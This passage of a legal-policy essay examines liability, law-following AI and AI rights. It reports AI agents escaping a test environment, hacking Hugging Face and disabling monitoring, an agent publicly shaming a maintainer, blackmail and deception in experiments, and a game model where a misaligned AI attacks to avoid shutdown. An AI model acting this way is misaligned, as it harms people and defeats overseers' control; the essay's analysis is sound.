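| Strict liability, but victims can trace only one operator in ten | $10 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the operator has only $2,000 to lose | $20 | Yes |

The last two rows show why strict liability may achieve little against hobbyists. Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem in the bottom row, since an insurer could pay the full $10,000 and would charge more to cover an agent that nobody supervises. Insurance would not help a victim who cannot find the operator.

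The most serious objection to strict liability is that careful operators pay as well as careless ones. Switching off an agent may also do more harm than good if its work benefits thousands of people who pay nothing for it, as free software often does. For example, an agent that writes free scientific software may be worth $50 to its operator but $5,000 to the scientists who use the code.

Victims might prefer to sue the company that built the model because it has more money than the operator. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so strict liability for defective products was largely unavailable. Gervais and Nay note that courts have begun to treat AI systems more like designed products. In the matplotlib case, however, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so it may be hard to show whose model wrote the article.

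### Treating the operator as the agent's employer

The law often makes one person answer for what another does on their behalf. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the cyclist can usually sue the driver's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gervais and Nay want courts to extend this principle to AI agents. A victim would then only have to show that the agent was doing the operator's work when it caused the harm.

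An employer is generally not responsible for an employee's acts that are unrelated to the job, such as a driver robbing a bank on his day off. MJ Rathbun's article was much closer to the agent's work, because the operator had told it to write a blog and respond to comments. A blackmail email from an agent that was supposed to fix bugs would be a harder case. If courts read the job narrowly, the rule will fail when an agent does something unexpected, but a broad reading turns it into strict liability.

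Criminal cases raise a further problem, because an employer's liability for a worker's crime normally depends on the worker having committed one. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so there may be no liability to pass on to the operator. Operators could also use a company to shield themselves from liability. Gervais and Nay point out that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company has no assets, a victim who wins in court may be unable to collect any damages.

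### Agent identity records

All of these rules work only if someone can find the operator. Shambaugh could not, and the operator's name is still not public. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook, a social network for agents that MJ Rathbun used for a time, required only an unverified X account. Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to ensure that AI agents can be identified and traced to their owners.

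A platform for sharing code could, for example, require anyone who connects an agent to prove who they are. The platform would keep the name private and label the account as an agent's. If the agent defamed or threatened someone, a court could order the platform to disclose the name. Car number plates work similarly, since the police can use one to find a car's owner but other drivers can't.

An operator could easily evade such a rule by running the agent through an account registered as a human's. To catch this, the platform would have to check every user's identity, which would end anonymity for a whistleblower or a programmer in a repressive country. A register would therefore mostly identify honest operators. It might still have been useful in the matplotlib case, because the operator did not hide that MJ Rathbun was an AI.

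Even if a court knew the operator's name, it would still need a log of instructions and actions to establish what the operator told the agent. The log would have to be stored where neither the operator nor the agent could change it. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

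### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing whether a company is liable for what its agents do without instructions. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has described it as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

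In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument focuses on decisions people made before the attack rather than on what the agents were trying to do, and it does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having wanted the attack.

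California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, like a factory that pollutes a town's air. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state considers the potential harm from unsafe testing greater than its social value.

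| Point | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI told it so; these are not 80 confirmed attacks |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before | Alleged |
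| OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke California law | No court has ruled |

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also reported unauthorised hacking by their systems. These reports may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but they also weaken any claim that nobody could have expected such an attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, an argument that does not depend on industry practice.

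California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is unlikely to change how a company of OpenAI's size behaves. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each affected person separately. A court order on testing would probably matter more than the penalties under either count.

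The strongest argument against this kind of liability is that it may discourage companies from looking for dangerous behaviour and reporting it. The figure of 80 incidents that Bonta has used against OpenAI came from the company itself. A competitor might respond by keeping poorer records. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. A fixed duty to report every incident, with lower penalties for companies that report promptly, would give them less reason to stay silent.

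Other lawsuits test some of the remaining legal routes. Four days earlier, four nonprofit organisations had brought a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report to the Philadelphia police that the plaintiffs attribute to an Anthropic model. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the state calls reckless conduct. That case concerns alleged harm from a chatbot, so a ruling might be of little use in cases about agents that act on their own.

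A victory for California would do little to help someone in Shambaugh's position. OpenAI is easy to find and has a great deal of money and records of its tests, while MJ Rathbun's operator was an anonymous individual. A public nuisance must also affect many people, and the agent attacked only Shambaugh.

### Project rules as a community norm

Matplotlib's policy is a norm that volunteers enforce by refusing code. It kept the agent's code out of the library, as intended. Shambaugh could apply it without going to court or knowing who the operator was.

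The agent complained that a project should judge code on its merits. The main reply is that judging takes time, and volunteers have little of it, while an agent can submit code day and night. Using invented figures, if a review takes half an hour and one in twenty agent submissions is useful, volunteers spend ten hours reviewing for each useful change. Projects also reserve some tasks for newcomers in order to train future maintainers, and that training is lost when an agent completes the task.

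An operator can evade the rule by submitting the agent's code under their own name. Maintainers can ask for an explanation, but the operator can have an AI write that too. Even so, the project is then dealing with a named person, who may care about being banned or embarrassed. Shambaugh sees this accountability as the difference between the agent and Ars Technica. Readers who learned of the invented quotations knew whom to blame, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. They could not put the same pressure on an anonymous operator.

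The rule also left one named volunteer to face the retaliation. Projects could reduce this risk by having software close such submissions automatically, or by announcing refusals in the name of the whole project. An agent could still attack the project, but it would have no obvious individual to shame.

Maintainers also need to refuse code from an agent that has attacked someone, for the same reason that targets should refuse to pay ransoms. This is easier for a large project than for a person who maintains a small library alone and would rather accept a harmless change than spend a week defending their reputation. If that person gives in, the agent may repeat the tactic, because OpenClaw agents keep notes that they read in later sessions. MJ Rathbun's second article on the dispute listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons.

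Shambaugh wrote his reply on the project's page mainly to explain to future agents how contributors should behave. MJ Rathbun apologised in response but kept submitting code elsewhere. Its account became inactive only around the time the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down.

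## Legal duties and contract rights for AI systems themselves

California's case against OpenAI, like nearly all existing law on AI, concerns what people and companies did. Some scholars want the law to apply to AI systems themselves too. One proposal would place legal duties on AI agents and require developers to build agents that comply with those duties. Another would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

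### An agent that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set out the first proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They contrast a law-following agent, which serves its user only within the law, with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search.

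Their example of a henchman is set in 2028. A criminal gang tells an agent to extort cryptocurrency, so the agent poses as an investor and joins an online group that discusses coins. Kendall, a 16-year-old member, has put $1,000 into a coin whose price rises a hundredfold, and he posts a screenshot of his gains. The agent uses data brokers to link his pseudonymous email address to his real name and to find contact details for hundreds of his relatives and classmates. It fabricates compromising images of him and threatens to send them to all those contacts unless he hands over 90% of his coins within 24 hours. Kendall pays $90,000, which the agent sends to the gang through a service that hides where coins came from.

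A duty to remove images would not have helped Kendall, because the gang threatened to send them privately. The police would have struggled to trace the gang. A human accomplice might have testified in return for a shorter sentence, but an AI agent has no such motive, and the gang may be able to erase the agent's memory. There would have been no threat if the agent had refused the job.

But many of the agent's steps look harmless on their own, such as joining a group, reading posts and looking up contact details. A gang could give each step to a separate agent without disclosing the plan. Then only the agents that make the images and write the demand would have a clear reason to refuse.

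### Duties without personhood

An AI agent is not a legal person, which is one reason extortion law is hard to apply to threats that no human ordered. O’Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can give an agent duties without making it a legal person. Rights and duties don't always go together in existing law. For example, the law protects small children and even corpses, though they have few or no duties. An AI agent would be the reverse case, with duties but no rights of its own.

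Their reason is that an agent can read a law and change its behaviour to comply. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

A court still could not imprison the agent, so the proposal relies on design, as speed bumps do, and makes people responsible for ensuring that their agents comply. Company law offers a precedent. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law.

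Extortion also requires intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have any. One option is to infer intent from the agent's instructions and from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Another is to create offences for agents with no intent requirement, based on whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. A blackmail email would then breach the agent's duty even if no human wanted it and nobody could establish what the agent intended.

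### Rules before and after deployment

The law could bind anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. Some proposed rules would apply after an agent breaks the law. Victims could sue a careless developer or hold a user responsible as if the agent were the user's employee, and the state could impose fines even if nobody was harmed. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that these rules are enough, because a capable agent may hide what it did, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and some defendants have no money or are legally immune.

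They therefore propose that, where the stakes are high, an agent should have to pass a test of how well it follows the law before anyone can deploy it. They are most confident about this for AI agents used by government. In one of their examples, a prison warden withholds medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden, but if an AI system ran the prison, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under the relevant statute and the state may be immune.

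The paper is more tentative about private companies. Requiring approval for every agent, as regulators do for medicines, could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. The paper's firmest proposal would therefore not apply to the gang in its example, which is neither a government nor a company that makes such disclosures.

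The gang could also avoid the rules by retraining an open-weight model until it stopped refusing. *Law-Following AI* offers several partial answers.

| Rule | Likely effect on the gang |
|---|---|
| Damages or fines after the harm | Little, unless the police find the gang |
| Ban on possessing a henchman | Lets police bring a charge before any threat, if they find the agent |
| Test before deployment | Stops the gang from renting a henchman from a law-abiding company |
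| Digital IDs that certify an agent as law-following | Let other agents refuse to deal with the gang's agent |
| Chips that run only certified agents | Block the agent on those chips, but not on older ones |

IDs would help most if businesses checked them too. Kendall cannot check the ID of an AI agent that pretends to be human, but a data broker could refuse to sell his relatives' phone numbers to an uncertified agent. Controls on chips are practical for the largest systems because few companies make advanced chips and data centres are hard to hide. They would do less to stop misuse of a small model on an ordinary computer, and writing a threatening email does not take a very large model.

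### Developers' own rules and how well models follow them

AI companies wrote similar rules for their models before any law required it. *Law-Following AI* quotes the versions in force around early 2025. Anthropic's "constitution", a list of principles used to train Claude, called for the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said that they "must not engage in illegal activity". An extortion demand would violate OpenAI's flat prohibition. It would also rank near the bottom under Anthropic's principle, which compared possible responses with each other.

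A company can rewrite such rules at any time, and its competitors need not adopt them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their users, since every refusal makes an agent less useful to someone, and many ordinary users may not mind if their agent breaks a few minor laws. A legal duty would stop companies in the same country from competing by offering such agents. Regulators had begun to consider the problem by early 2025, when a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should examine.

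Written rules do not show how models behave. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests, regardless of what its constitution said, although later Claude models reportedly did not. Those tests measured whether a model makes threats without being asked. The record is weaker on refusing criminals who ask for help, which the tests did not measure. For example, the people who allegedly attacked Mexican government agencies soon got around Claude's refusals.

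Even a high refusal rate may not deter a persistent criminal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to write an extortion demand, and each try costs $1 and has the same chance of success. The gang would need 20 tries on average and spend $20, far less than the $90,000 Kendall paid. At a 99.9% refusal rate, the average cost would still be only $1,000. Refusals become a serious obstacle if the company closes the account after the second or third attempt. A useful test would count how many tries a determined user needs and check whether a model that refuses a whole extortion plan will carry it out in small steps.

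### Vague laws

An agent meant to obey the law must still work out what the law forbids. An agent that collects debts for a firm can lawfully warn a debtor that the firm will sue, but a threat to tell his employer about the debt may be lawful in one country and extortion in another. The agent must both recall the relevant rule and apply it to the facts. In one set of tests that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, which can also look up the law.

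Looking up a statute doesn't settle what it means. An agent that relies on its own reading might reach an odd conclusion and act on it thousands of times. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties its behaviour to a human authority. But the prediction must not include the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and some questions about government power never reach a court. The proposal does not require perfect caution, since people also take actions that might turn out to be illegal. Someone must still decide how much legal risk an agent may take for a user who wants it to act aggressively.

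Agents that obey the letter of the law may also search for gaps in it. If one finds a form of pressure that legislators forgot to prohibit, many others could use it before a legislature can respond. Court rulings are also a risk, because a single judge's decision could change how every law-following agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges could hear such cases.

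They also worry about dictatorships, because requiring agents to obey the law is a weak safeguard when the law itself is bad. Where the law punishes criticism of the government, a law-following agent would help officials coerce critics, while a human official might hesitate.

### Why a misaligned AI might attack first

All of this assumes that developers can train an agent to respect the law. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods do not strongly guarantee this. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if that training fails. They imagine a future AI system that does most jobs at least as well as people, plans ahead and is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that humans do not want. The system would have some chance of defeating humanity, but it could also lose.

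Under current law, an AI system with its own goals belongs to the company that built it. If it shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its own goals after being switched off or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as human attacks on the AI, and they define an AI attack as anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

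| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This bargaining failure is an example of a prisoner's dilemma.

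The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why punishment fails in this game

Punishment deters people by making them worse off than if they had obeyed. Salib and Goldstein argue that a court could not threaten the AI in this game with anything worse than what it already expects, which is that humans will shut it down. A court also could not punish the AI after a successful attack, because no court would be left.

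A simple right not to be switched off is also unreliable. Suppose the right makes humans treat the AI better while they still control its work, so that the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. The AI will obey, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would still have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, and the AI would then attack. A promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, because humans would gain by breaking it.

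### Small trades instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If either side cheated, the other could sue over that one deal, which is small enough for a court to handle. A contract not to attack each other would not work, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack.

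In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With contract rights, attacking is no longer always the best choice, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, so peace is possible but not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans can still control the AI. Humans would then give up the chance to take everything the AI produces, which should make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

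The model's result also depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that it would generally just require more trades. But if a party values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. At 0.05%, the series is worth 6,000, so trading is better. A small risk before each trade that the other side will attack has much the same effect as discounting.

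Contracts would be of little use to an AI without two further rights. It needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could seize whatever it earned. It also needs the right to sue over deliberate harm, because otherwise humans could tell it to accept their terms or face deletion. Salib and Goldstein's earlier summary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), warns that its contracts would then become concessions to threats. The 2026 article compares such threats to those of Portugal's inquisitors, who singled out rich Jewish merchants to extort their wealth by threatening an inquisition. The extortion also destroyed honest business, because foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones.

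The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea more than they support a forecast about AI, because people, unlike AI systems, cannot quickly copy themselves, and neither side in these studies expected to stop needing the other.

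### Would a very powerful AI respect a court?

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have no reason to obey a judge. They say that giving such a system rights would make no difference, because humanity would lose either way. Their proposal is for AI systems of intermediate power, for which a war would be risky and bring heavy losses.

They think this intermediate stage could last a long time, because an AI may benefit from human work even if it does every job better than humans. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 for it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work.

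This depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Another objection is that legal rights add nothing because both sides will follow their interests anyway. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans are not a single decision-maker. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI is legally property, even if she thinks enforcing it would keep the peace. A company is equally unlikely to give an outdated model its own bank account unless the law requires it. Changing the law would coordinate these people and let the AI know what to expect from them.

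### Do contract rights make AI more dangerous?

An AI that can earn money can buy computing power, political influence or weapons. It might trade peacefully for ten years and then attack once it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, rights would only delay the conflict. They admit that a later attack could be much more destructive.

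The reply depends on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. If rights cut the chance of conflict from 10% to 5% but made an attack more than twice as destructive, they would increase the expected damage.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it could require the AI to report how it uses its computing power. They would also deny it rights to privacy and to make copies of itself. Fines could deter the AI because its rights would give it property and future trade to lose. They want penalties to reflect how much a violation helps the AI escape control, since a violation such as buying a weapon may do no immediate harm.

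Like law-following AI, these duties depend on someone detecting violations by a system that may be good at hiding them. The rights could also be hard to withdraw once AI systems are part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack, but an AI that gained power gradually might never give such a clear warning.

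## Contract and consumer law when AI agents negotiate

An AI agent can make a contract for its user but not yet for itself, though Salib and Goldstein think it should be able to. The law on deals that people make through employees and brokers is centuries old, and much of it also works for software. Courts can use it to undo many bad deals between two agents, but they can do very little when the agents fail to reach a deal they should have made.

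Suppose Ana wants a used piano and tells her AI agent to spend no more than $5,000. Ben, a dealer, would sell one for anything above $4,000, and an agent on his website answers enquiries. The two agents exchange nine messages in a few seconds, which neither Ana nor Ben reads, and settle on $4,600. The next morning Ana changes her mind and says she never agreed to anything.

### Who has to honour the deal

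In the United States, Ana would probably have to pay. American states have widely adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The Maine Legislature's version adds that ordinary law determines the contract's terms. A federal statute from 2000, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, as the software company TinyFish points out.

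Courts can fill this gap with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Gervais and Nay explain that someone who delegates a decision normally bears the risk of how the agent makes it. Ben would be in the same position as Ana if he regretted the deal, even if he had told his agent never to go below $4,700, because his website presented the agent as able to sell pianos and Ana had no way of knowing about the limit. For example, Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for a price that its customer service software had promised, a case cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026).

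UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a similar set of rules that any country can adopt. The parties can agree on how to decide whose action a system's action is. Otherwise, it belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. In its guide, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Users cannot disown an action merely because the result surprised them. They also cannot avoid the consequences of breaking a law merely because software broke it, so Ben could not answer a fraud claim by blaming his agent.

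The Model Law dates from 2024 and has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. That may take years, but UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce now applies in more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The Commonwealth has drafted a model law to help its members adopt the newer texts.

Desai and Riedl would rather prevent unwanted deals through software design than apply rules written for human agents. For example, the interface Ana's agent uses to place orders could reject any payment above $5,000. They note that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty that human agents owe, so Ana would want to know if her free agent came from a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale.

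### Lies and mistakes

Now suppose Ben's agent had claimed that another buyer was offering $4,500 when no such buyer existed. Ana can generally cancel a contract if she accepted it because she justifiably relied on a false statement of fact. Under agency law, Ben is responsible for the lie if his agent told it while doing its job.

AI agents can tell such lies without being told to. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. They told one agent to minimise cost and secure access to the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the allowed rounds. The agents consistently misrepresented their positions, for instance by inventing budget ceilings. An AI coding tool designed and ran most of the experiment, which covered only one kind of deal, so it is poor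 evidence of how often commercial agents lie.

Courts tolerate some bluffing. Ben can say that he won't go below $4,500 even if he would, because experienced buyers don't take such statements literally. A false claim that another buyer is interested is easier to challenge. A false claim about a budget ceiling falls somewhere between the two, and courts may disagree about it.

Ben's agent might instead drop a zero and sell the piano for $460. Courts can often undo a contract when one side made a serious mistake and the other knew or should have known. UNCITRAL offers countries a similar optional article, under which Ana could not rely on the sale if Ben could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it. The article would not help a seller whose agent merely bargains badly. Desai and Riedl mention a 2025 experiment in which people persuaded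 an Anthropic model running a small shop to sell items at a loss. An owner who has read about that experiment would find it hard to argue that such a sale was unexpected.

It is also unclear what Ana "knew" if she was asleep when her agent bought the piano. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020, after trading software had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, and refused to undo the trades on the ground of mistake. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the price. UNCITRAL considered telling judges to look at a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but eventually left the matter to them.

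### Duress when the target is software

Duress is a ground for cancelling a contract that someone accepted because of an improper threat. The victim usually has to show that the threat led to the agreement and that she had no reasonable alternative. Suppose Ben's agent finds an old post in which Ana mentions that her lease forbids pianos. Ben's agent writes to Ana's agent, "pay $4,950 or we tell your landlord", and Ana's agent pays.

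Ben's threat concerned Ana's home, and it would have been improper if he had sent it to her directly. Ben might argue that nobody was frightened, since only software read the message, but if the law treats her agent's acceptance as hers, it should also treat a threat made to the agent as a threat to her. Otherwise, people could avoid the law of duress by threatening the agent instead of its user.

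A threat that affects only the agent is harder to classify. If Ben's agent threatens to report Ana's agent for misconduct, Ana may lose only a subscription she can replace in five minutes, so a court might find that she had a reasonable alternative. A company that handles all its purchases through one agent would have a stronger claim.

It may also be hard to prove that the threat caused the agreement. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) found that AI reviewers that approved another agent's request after a threat never cited the threat as their reason. An expert could instead rerun the negotiation many times with the threat deleted. If Ana's agent then refuses to pay $4,950 in most runs, the threat probably mattered. The expert would need the same model version and settings, which the agent's supplier may not have kept.

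Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. American courts usually look for both a lack of meaningful choice and very one-sided terms. A buyer who signs 90 pages of small print can argue that she had no real chance to understand them, but the seller may reply that her AI agent read them all in a second. A contract to buy a piano for $4,600 is not unconscionable just because a better negotiator would have bought it for $4,300. People who hire a poor negotiator generally have to honour what he agreed, and the same is likely true of people who use a cheap AI agent.

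### An experiment with two calendars

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when one agent pressures another during a negotiation. Two AI assistants had to schedule a one-hour meeting between their users, team leads in the same organisation. Each assistant saw only its own user's calendar, which had eight slots. The slot one user preferred always clashed with a booking in the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suited both. The first assistant scored 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting.

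In the coercion runs, the first assistant could place a permanent negative review on the professional record of the other assistant's user. It could also report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended.

| Instruction to the first assistant | Won its preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
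| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Coercion secured the preferred meeting slot about twenty times as often as fair negotiation, but so many talks failed that the average score barely rose. The coercion figures are not directly comparable with the others because those runs stopped after 8 messages instead of 12 and the first assistant was not allowed to compromise. More time might have produced more meetings. Deception scored much higher than coercion because the other assistant usually believed the lie and booked the meeting.

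The results depended heavily on which model the other user had. When the first assistant used persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the disputed slot in 1% of runs, compared with 47% for Gemma 4 31B and 62% for GPT-5.4 mini, both smaller models. People who rely on a weaker agent may lose out repeatedly without noticing. The experiment compared only three models, so differences in training may matter more than size. When the first assistant used deception, Sonnet gave up the slot in 53% of runs.

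Sonnet's resistance also often left its user without a meeting. It offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs, but the other assistant usually held out, and 62% of the runs ended without a meeting. Under coercion, 83% of Sonnet's negotiations failed. The coercive assistant also did worse, scoring at most about 0.15 on average against Sonnet, compared with 0.5 when it negotiated fairly. Against GPT-5.4 mini, the coercive assistant got its preferred slot 73% of the time. Threats, like ransom demands, therefore benefited the assistant making them only when the other agent gave in.

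Some models also rarely make threats, even when told to. Across all the coercion tests, two Claude models threatened the other agent in 21 of about 4,460 runs, all of them in the scheduling task.

### Why the law does little about missing deals

If an assistant wins a slot by lying, the two users have an agreement that someone can challenge. In a commercial case, the court could read the contract, compare the price with the market, and hear from a party who wants her money back. If the talks fail, there is no agreement to cancel. A judge who wanted to impose one would have to choose the price and know that both sides would have gained from the deal.

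The law also protects the freedom to refuse a deal. Some countries make people pay compensation for breaking off talks in bad faith, and American labour law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, but neither rule forces a party to accept an offer.

Some good deals fail even if nobody threatens, makes a mistake or behaves unreasonably. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two parties each privately know what a trade is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether trading would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. In their standard example, a buyer values an item at v and a seller values it at c. Each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Trading creates a gain of v − c, so they should trade whenever v is greater than c.

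As in the earlier used-car sale, the buyer and seller both have a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. A procedure can make honesty worthwhile only by leaving each of them enough of the gain from trade. In this example, there is enough gain to do that only if the average per completed trade is at least 1/2. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be 1/3. Excluding trades with a gain below 1/4 raises the average to 1/2, so the best possible procedure allows a trade only when v − c is at least 1/4.

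The cost of this rule follows from how often each gap occurs. A gap of size d has a density of 1 − d, because large gaps are rarer than small ones:

gain if every worthwhile trade happens = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6 = 32/192

gain under the best procedure = ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 27/192

The best procedure therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. It loses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable. Real negotiations can do worse because the parties may not use the best procedure.

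### Agents that license copyright works

AI companies need text, music and pictures to train their models, and many owners want to be paid. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that owners and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, and it cites a count of 97 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies. One of the deals, with News Corp, was reportedly worth over $250 million. The New York Times considered a deal with OpenAI before suing it in 2023, while the music companies Suno and Udio settled disputes and signed licences with Warner.

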